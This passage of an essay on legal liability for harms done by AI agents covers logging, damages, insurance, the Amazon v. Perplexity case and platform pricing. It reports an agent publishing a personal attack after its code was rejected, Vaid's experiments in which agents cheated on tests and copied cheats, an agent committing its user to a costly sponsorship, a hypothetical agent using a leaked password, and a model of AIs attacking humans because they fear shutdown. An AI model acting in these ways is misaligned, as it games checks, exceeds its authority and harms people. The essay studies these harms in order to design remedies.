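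Tracing is much harder when the chain doesn't end at a familiar account. In Arbel and colleagues' story, the trail leads to a copy of Claude that nobody claims, and some of the other agents no longer exist. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) discusses a real incident from February 2026, in which an autonomous coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after the project rejected its code. The agent's operator later came forward, but victims can't count on operators to do so.

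### Identity and logs

Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" for a link between each thing an AI does and a human principal. They compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. Srinivasan describes how much of the technology existed by 2026:

- NIST, the US standards agency, announced an initiative on AI agent standards in February and made agent identity a research priority.
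- OpenTelemetry, a software project, has published common formats for recording agents' actions, decisions and use of tools.
- Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol define how agents communicate across company boundaries.
- A group at the World Wide Web Consortium is working towards open standards for agent identity.
- Singapore launched the first government framework specifically for AI agents in January.

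Srinivasan argues that the law fails to require the use of such tools. She would require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. In the tea example, this record would reveal the missing word "boxes". She adds that logs are of little use without verified identities, because even with a perfect record, the victim of an unknown agent has nobody to sue.

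Another difficulty is that the firm most likely to face a claim often controls the log. Yao wants courts to treat missing or selective records as evidence against whoever controlled them, and in some cases to shift the burden of proof. A firm without logs would then have to show that its agent did not cause the harm. This gives firms a reason to keep records, but only if they expect victims to trace the harm to them. An independent record is more reliable, because the operator of a shared service can count A's requests regardless of what A's own log contains.

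### When agents copy one another

Vaid also studied how cheating spreads, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid made one agent in each network cheat every time and another 64 behave honestly. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

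That gap could partly reflect other differences, such as some problems tempting more agents to cheat. But in a separate experiment with the same model, Vaid changed only the record that agents saw, and showing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, no agent cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, never cheated.

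Suppose each agent belongs to a different firm and every cheat costs a customer 60. Firm P's agent cheats first, and firm Q's agent copies it, for a total harm of 120. P's agent could have prevented all 120 by behaving, because Q's agent would have had nothing to copy, while Q's agent could have prevented only its own 60. A court would therefore have to charge P 120 and Q 60 to make each firm pay for all the harm it could have prevented. That comes to 180, which is 60 more than the customers lost. If the court awards only the actual loss, at least one firm pays less than the harm it could have prevented. The state could collect the other 60 as a fine.

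It would also be hard to prove who copied whom. In one of Vaid's experiments, every cheating agent wrote its own version of the trick, so comparing the code would not show where the trick came from. A court would need a record of what each agent had read.

It is simpler to charge each firm for its own agent's cheating, and then ask who could easily have stopped the spread. The platform may have been able to, by repairing the faulty test or warning agents about it. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. Developers may have been able to as well, since some models copied almost every time and one never did. An order against P alone would come too late, because other agents would already have seen the trick. Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading either, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing cheats that the AI reviewer had nearly always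 rejected.

### Putting a figure on the loss

A log can show how long B's agent waited, but B still has to prove what the delay cost, and many losses are too small to be worth proving. In the earlier example, 600 firms each lose 0.10 a day because of A's querying. Over a year, that is 36.50 per firm and 21,900 in total. If a claim costs 50 to bring, nobody sues and A pays nothing. If software could prepare and decide a claim at a cost of 1, each firm would gain 35.50 by claiming once a year.

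Such a system might read the service's logs and award a fixed sum for each delayed request. Laboratory experiments are somewhat encouraging. Vaid's AI reviewer identified nearly every cheat, and an AI judge in Wyse and colleagues' board game decided whether a written agreement covered each move. But neither AI had to put a monetary value on a loss, and no real money was at stake.

Low fees would also attract false claims, since a fee of 1 would not deter somebody from inventing a loss of 36.50. Paying a fixed sum for each delay would give claimants less to invent, because the service's records would show who had waited. But if the operator's records are good enough to settle 600 claims, the operator could charge A for its requests and avoid the claims. Automated adjudication would be more useful for harms that a platform cannot price in advance, such as false stock figures, and for victims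 who need compensation.

Damages equal to the harm are too low if injurers often escape liability. Suppose each harm A causes B is 60, and B notices half of the harms and can trace half of those to A. A then pays one time in four, an average of 15 per harm. The standard remedy in law and economics is to divide the harm by the chance that the injurer will be held liable. Here that sets damages at 60 divided by one-quarter, or 240, so A expects to pay 60 for each harm.

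This multiplier is hard to set because courts would have to estimate how many harms nobody notices, and the chance of being caught varies between firms. A firm that keeps complete logs might be caught every time, so charging it 240 would make it pay four times the harm and encourage it to stop logging. The court should charge that firm 60 and keep the higher figure for firms that hide the harm they do. If B received the whole 240 for a loss of 60, people would also have a reason to get harmed on purpose. To avoid this, B could receive 60 and the state the other 180.

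### Operators who cannot pay

The multiplier also fails if the injurer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in a 1986 article. Suppose an operator gains 40 from querying that does 60 of harm, so it ought to stop.

| Damages | Chance of having to pay | Operator's assets | Expected cost | Does it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 100 | 60 | Yes |
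| 60 | 25% | 100 | 15 | No |
| 240 | 25% | 1,000 | 60 | Yes |
| 240 | 25% | 100 | 25 | No |
| 100 | 60% | 100 | 60 | Yes |

An operator with assets of 100 cannot lose more than that, so damages of 240 cost it an average of only 25. Raising the award further would not increase that average, but better tracing would. If identity checks and logs raised the chance of liability to 60%, damages of 100 would be enough, and the operator could pay them.

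A veto has the same weakness if the operator ignores it, because fines for disobeying a court come out of the same assets that damages would. Courts can jail people who defy an injunction, but only if they can find them. A veto works better where software can block the agent until it has paid.

### Who should pay

If the operator can't pay, the victim will try to collect from the user who gave the instruction, the deployer who put the agent into service, the developer who built it, or any assets the agent itself holds.

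Yao would often spare the user from liability. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao compares the man to somebody who hires an independent contractor, because he set the goal and the agent chose the means. Yao would therefore place responsibility mainly on the companies that let the agent make such commitments without asking him, unless the man had knowingly given it broad discretion. If an agent abandons its user's goal altogether, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable.

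A deployer is usually easier for a victim to find, as the retailer was in the tea example. The deployer also chooses the agent and sets its permissions. Gabison and Xian note that courts can hold a deployer liable for choosing or supervising an agent carelessly. But many deployers will be small firms with few assets.

Developers tend to have more money and more control over the design. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable. The bill would also cancel contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. Gabison and Xian, following Coase, instead want providers and users to divide the risk by contract once the law is clear.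 Such contracts can put the risk on whoever can reduce it most cheaply, but they can also leave it with a firm that cannot pay damages.

*Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses a case from medicine to show that pursuing the richest company in the chain can do damage. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and earned only a few thousand dollars from it. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million. Many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and patents for new implants fell substantially. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in making the implants. A company that supplies a general AI model to thousands of small deployers might also stop selling to them, as the implant suppliers did.

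Liability can also encourage safer products. When American states capped some of the damages that patients could claim from doctors, medical device patents fell by an average of 15%. Galasso and Luo attribute this mainly to doctors having less reason to buy devices that reduced their risk. Deployers who had to pay for harm would likewise look for safer agents, even if developers paid nothing directly. This is a reason to charge the deployer first. The developer could then pay if the deployer cannot and a better design would have prevented the harm.

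### Agents with assets of their own

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI acting for it would have to present a digital certificate linking the action to the company and its owners. A victim could sue the company without working out which copy of the AI was responsible, just as a corporation can be liable when nobody knows which employee did wrong. The AIs running the company would need its money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have a reason to avoid having to pay damages.

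The certificate works better for contracts than for break-ins, because a seller can insist on seeing it before making a deal, while an intruder has no reason to present it. An owner could also spread its agents across many A-corps, each with assets of 100, which would recreate the judgment-proof problem. To prevent this, the law would have to require minimum assets or let victims collect from the owners.

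*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) goes further and proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Salib and Goldstein worry about conflict between humans and future AIs that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argue that threatening such an AI with penalties would achieve little if it already expected its owner to switch it off. In their model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so both attack. If contracts are enforceable, the two sides can trade instead and each gains 3 from every deal, so after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

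An AI with property would also have something to lose by harming another firm's agent. But the model's result holds only if the AI is patient. If it valued each deal 0.1% less than the one before, all future trade would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would still be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein also accept that the result depends on people continuing to have something worth trading.

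Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, objects that legal personality would not make AIs traceable. An AI with debts could create anonymous agents to do its work and secretly send it the proceeds. Fagan would keep AI as property. The creator of a traceable AI would also own that AI's offspring, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. An untraceable AI would generally belong to whoever first took control of it, and the state could offer a bounty for capturing one that was not otherwise worth the effort.

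This would make somebody responsible for future harm, but it might not compensate B for a past loss. If the new owner of an AI worth 100 had to take on its debt of 240, nobody would capture it for a bounty of less than 140. If the new owner did not have to take on the debt, B would get nothing.

Rights for AIs could also interfere with safety measures. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that if a defective system were a person with fundamental rights, recalling it as carmakers recall cars would have to respect those rights. Political opposition is also considerable. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) mentions efforts to deny AI systems legal personhood, as well as a declaration published by the Future of Life Institute that calls for a ban. However, courts may not need to recognise AIs as persons to seize assets they hold. Courts can already seize a ship to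 satisfy a claim without giving the ship any rights.

### Insurance and bonds

Insurance could provide the money that an operator lacks. Yao reports that insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, including one for small businesses that HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced in March 2026. But Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk is "silent", meaning it comes from policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Anat Lior told Douglas that insurers normally deal with silent cover only after a big loss. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said that clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

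Silent cover may compensate victims, but it does little to encourage care, because the premium does not reflect how a firm's agents behave. Yao suggests charging lower premiums to firms whose agents keep good logs and ask for confirmation before risky acts.

The operators who most need insurance have little reason to buy it. The operator with assets of 100 would pay at least 60 per harmful act to insure against damages of 240, but would lose only 25 on average if uninsured. Such an operator would buy insurance only if it were compulsory, and the insurer would still have to know how often the operator did harm.

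A bond makes the money available before the agent acts, though the schemes that Tomašev and colleagues and *AgentCity* describe are still designs. To secure damages of 240, the operator would have to borrow at least 140, but if better tracing raised the chance of liability to 60%, a bond of 100 would be enough. A bond also helps when nobody can find the agent's owner, because the platform holding the bond can pay B as long as it knows which account caused the harm.

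## What courts, legislators and platforms have chosen so far

American judges had to choose between vetoes and damages for automated systems long before AI agents existed. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), the defendant's website compared auctions across many sites. Its crawler, a program that reads web pages automatically, sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, between 1% and 2% of eBay's traffic. The two companies discussed a licence but could not agree on how the crawler would search. eBay blocked the crawler's addresses, and Bidder's Edge got around the block by sending its requests through other computers.

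A federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's site, relying on trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property. One crawler did little harm, but the judge reasoned that if he allowed it, others would follow and might together overload eBay's system. The order gave eBay a veto, because Bidder's Edge could not keep crawling and pay damages instead. A veto suits congestion better when one company owns the servers, since a crawler then needs permission only from that company, rather than from every user it slows down.

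Three years later, in Intel v. Hamidi, the Supreme Court of California limited this kind of claim. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. Lower courts ordered him to stop, but the state's supreme court reversed them by four votes to three. The emails had not damaged or slowed Intel's computers, and the majority did not count the time employees spent reading them as harm to the computers. It also rejected Epstein's argument that servers should be treated like land, where entry without permission is enough for a claim.

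After Hamidi, the owner of a system can claim damages, and may get an injunction, only if the messages harm the system. Without such harm, the owner has no claim but may still filter out the messages, because the sender has no right to have them delivered. The side with the better software then wins, as the stronger side does in the conflicts Calabresi and Melamed began with.

Neither case would help firm B much. Firm A's querying slows the service, which is the kind of harm Hamidi requires, but the servers belong to the operator, so the operator would have to bring the claim.

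### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first big dispute over AI agents also concerned access. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. All requests to Amazon come from the user's own computer, never from Perplexity's servers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

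According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant's traffic. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. On 31 October Amazon's lawyer formally demanded that Perplexity stop, and Amazon sued on 4 November.

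Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the judge thought Amazon likely to win because Amazon itself had not given permission, even though customers had let the Assistant into their accounts. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had similarly held that a platform may shut out a third party even if users have shared their passwords with it (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

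The injunction briefly let Amazon veto its customers' choice of agent. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March that two appeals judges had suspended the injunction.

On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They called the Assistant a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary people to criminal liability for using an agent.

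The judges also considered how much harm the Assistant did. A court normally grants a preliminary injunction only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that damages could not later make good, so the test favours damages wherever they would be adequate. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a shopper. Cooley reports that the judges found this evidence weak and abstract, and that Amazon's security concerns did not convince them. The judges wrote that an injunction, by contrast, "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

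Perplexity had told the court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and show shoppers more advertisements, according to Law360. If that is right, part of Amazon's loss comes from ordinary competition and calls for no remedy, though harm from a security breach could call for one.

### What the ruling left open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking statutes. Amazon may still bring claims in contract or tort, and a footnote preserves its power to regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley and Ropes & Gray point out that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly, might lead to a different result. The same purchase could then be lawful or unlawful depending on which computer sent the request,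 even though the effect on Amazon would be the same.

The reasoning may also leave intrusions that nobody ordered outside the statute. Suppose the haulier in the earlier example asked only for an early slot at the port, and its agent decided by itself to use the leaked password. If the agent is a tool, it cannot violate the statute. The haulier used the tool but did not intend the break-in, and the developer may never have contacted the port's system. The port might then have to sue for negligence, which usually leads to damages. A court could avoid this result by treating more autonomous agents differently, an option the judges left open.

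The legal position of users is also uncertain. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its own customers. He worries that people would have to check for permission before visiting any website. He accepts that server operators need some legal power against hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then changed its approach by filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the court's description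 of how the Assistant works turned out to be wrong, the ruling would lose much of its factual basis.

The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Shoppers who used Muse saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords. Amazon did not need a court order to block Muse, but it may have to keep updating the block, as it did with Comet.

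### Bargaining after a lost injunction

Losing an injunction changes what a platform can charge for access. Suppose an agent's developer gains 100 a day from access to a retailer's site, and this costs the retailer 60. The table shows what each would gain or lose without a deal, compared with a day of no access, and what price they could then agree on.

| What the retailer can do | Developer without a deal | Retailer without a deal | Possible price of access |
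|---|---|---|---|
| Get an injunction | 0 | 0 | 60 to 100 |
| Sue for 60, with an even chance of winning and legal costs of 5 for each side | +65 | −35 | 25 to 35 |
| Block the agent 40% of the time, at a cost of 10 | +60 | −46 | 14 to 40 |
| Nothing | +100 | −60 | None |

With an injunction, the retailer can refuse any payment below its full loss. If it can only sue for damages, both sides settle for roughly what they expect a court to award. Even imperfect blocking lets the retailer charge for access, because the developer will pay for reliable access and the retailer saves the expense of blocking. If the retailer can neither sue nor block, the developer has no reason to pay.

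In this example, access is worth more to the developer than it costs the retailer, so losing the injunction mostly shifts money between them. If access cost the retailer 140, the developer would still go ahead, because it would expect to pay only 70 in damages and 5 in legal costs, and the two together would be worse off. The retailer could still pay the developer to stay away, if they could bargain at little cost and other developers didn't then demand the same payment.

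MercExchange, a small company, won a patent claim against eBay, but in 2006 the US Supreme Court held that winning a patent case does not automatically entitle the patent holder to an injunction. The trial court then refused one, so MercExchange could demand payment but could not veto eBay's use of the patents. eBay bought the patents in a 2008 settlement.

A claimant who loses under one law may also turn to another. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn and at first obtained an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, according to Ropes & Gray, and the case ended in 2022 with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon may hope for a similar outcome, but it would have to show that Perplexity was itself bound by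 Amazon's terms or was otherwise responsible for customers who broke them.

Amazon has also signalled that it is open to working with other companies' agents and has advertised for someone with experience in "agentic commerce", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison supports a veto, but because such apps usually work under negotiated terms, it also suggests that Amazon might sell its permission.

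### What legislators have done

Legislators have largely settled on a property rule for computer break-ins. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalize intentional access to a computer system without right. Offering to pay for the damage is not a defense. Recent laws on other harms caused by software mostly provide for damages and mostly protect consumers.

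The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness. The directive eases some of the problems of tracing harm, because courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

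But they would rarely help firm B. Article 5 gives the right to compensation to natural persons, not companies. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Under the preamble, purely economic loss does not by itself give rise to liability. B therefore has no claim under the directive if A's agent corrupts B's stock records, although a person whose family photographs the same agent destroyed might have one if the agent was defective.

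A second EU proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered more victims by helping companies as well as people prove claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's contract and tort law therefore still governs most losses between firms' agents in Europe.

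Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for the harm it caused. The ban protects firms as well as consumers, because it limits what any defendant can plead. But it removes one defence without creating a new claim, so B would still need a contract, a careless act or some other ground for suing A. Under a narrower rule that Utah passed in 2024, a company that breaks the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. The state enforces those laws with fines, so the victim may receive nothing.

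These statutes do not show that legislators considered conflicts between agents and chose damages over vetoes. They wrote the European rules with injured consumers in mind, who could not have negotiated beforehand. Firms can more often protect themselves by contract, which may be one reason legislators have left them to do so.

### Prices and penalties set by platforms

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, but it works only if the crawler's owner cooperates. When Amazon used the file to exclude several OpenAI crawlers, EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* noted that the exclusion was not legally binding.

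Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began testing a stronger version called "pay per crawl" in July 2025. A site's owner sets a price per request. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the price and the code 402, which the web's designers reserved for "payment required" but websites had hardly used. The crawler can then repeat the request and accept the price, or leave. It can also include a maximum price in its first request. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site. Crawlers sign their requests with a cryptographic key so that others cannot impersonate them.

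Pay per crawl is a property rule with a posted price, much like Seb Krier's "clean air fee" but simpler. Cloudflare launched it with one flat price for a whole site, regardless of the hour or the crawler's purpose. A flat price prevents some worthwhile deals but avoids haggling.

Payment protocols extend the idea to other transactions. In 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, which uses the same code to let software pay for a service as it requests it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, records a user's instructions in signed "mandates". A mandate might list the exact items to buy, or it might let the agent spend up to $200 on shoes. If the agent then buys a $400 pair, the record shows that it exceeded its authority. These protocols make deals easier to write and enforce, but they don't help someone whom an agent harms outside a transaction.

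Some platforms set damages in advance instead. Since November 2024, the terms of the social network X have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses beyond a million in one day, or 1.5 cents per post. X also forbids collecting its data without permission, so the charge supplements a veto. Courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. Copyright law may also prevent X from enforcing its terms. In 2024 a federal court dismissed X's original complaint against Bright Data, a data-collection company, partly because X's attempt to control the copying of public posts conflicted with that law.

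Cloud providers use set payments in the other direction, paying customers when service falls short. Amazon's terms for its EC2 cloud servers have offered customers a credit of 10% of the bill if monthly uptime falls below 99.99%, 30% below 99%, and the whole bill below 95%. If a shared service made a similar promise about delays, B would collect from the operator without having to find out that A had caused them. The operator could then charge or limit A under a separate contract, so A and B would need no contract with each other. The operator would also have a financial reason to control A's traffic. But these credits usually depend on the customer's bill, not its loss, so a firm that paid little for the service would receive little even if it lost a lot when the service failed.

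### Private bodies and neighbourly norms

In *Contracting into Liability Rules*, Robert Merges (1996) studied industries in which many firms hold vetoes over things that others need. He found that when the same firms deal with one another repeatedly, they often create an organisation to set prices for all of them. For example, American songwriters and publishers founded ASCAP in 1914. A broadcaster can buy one licence for ASCAP's whole catalogue without asking each composer, and ASCAP divides the money by its own formula. Its members have in effect exchanged their vetoes for a liability rule that they run themselves.

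Merges thinks industry bodies such as ASCAP can set prices better than lawmakers can, because their members know the industry and can change a price that no longer fits. In 1909 Congress let anyone record a published song for two cents a copy, and the rate didn't change until 1978. Merges therefore argues that lawmakers should often grant strong vetoes and leave firms to build liability rules on top of them. But a body that sets everyone's prices may behave like a cartel, and ASCAP has operated under an antitrust decree since 1941.

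Publishers facing AI crawlers have begun to follow this pattern. The RSL Collective, which launched in September 2025 with support from companies including Reddit and Yahoo, modeled itself on ASCAP. Publishers post machine-readable terms, which can include a charge for each crawler visit or each time an AI uses their work in an answer, and the collective negotiates for its members. This arrangement depends on publishers being able to refuse access. Cloudflare's blocking helps them do that in practice, although rulings like the one for Perplexity make refusal harder to enforce in court.

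Other harms between agents fit the pattern less well. Firms that A slows down on a shared service have no veto to pool, and the operator usually sets the charges. The operator belongs to its shareholders, not the firms that suffer the delay, so it lacks the main advantage Merges found in private bodies. Users could negotiate limits with the operator as a group, but each would have a reason to let the others do the work.

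The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that some neighbours manage without either kind of rule. *Order without Law* (1991) describes his study of rural Shasta County, California, where cattle strayed onto other people's land, the same conflict Coase had used. The law made ranchers liable in some parts of the county and not in others, but residents took little notice. They believed that a good neighbour controls his animals, whatever the law says, and they kept rough mental accounts of favours and damage over many years. If a rancher ignored complaints, they gossiped about him, and in serious cases they might drive his animals away. Few asked for money, and fewer hired a lawyer.

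Robots.txt began as a norm of this kind among people who built early websites and crawlers, and companies still enforce it through gossip and exclusion. In August 2025 Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around robots.txt instructions and removed it from a list of trusted bots. Perplexity disputed the accusation. Long relationships do not always lead to a quiet settlement. Constantin describes Amazon and Meta as business partners, but that did not prevent the dispute over Muse.

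Ellickson expected norms to work in close-knit groups, where people meet often, can retaliate, and hear how others have behaved. A few large platforms and agent developers may come to resemble such a group, but the thousands of small firms that run agents probably will not, particularly if an agent can return under a new name. Norms had a similar limit in Shasta County. When a car hit a cow on the highway, the driver was usually a stranger, and the people involved turned to insurers and the law.
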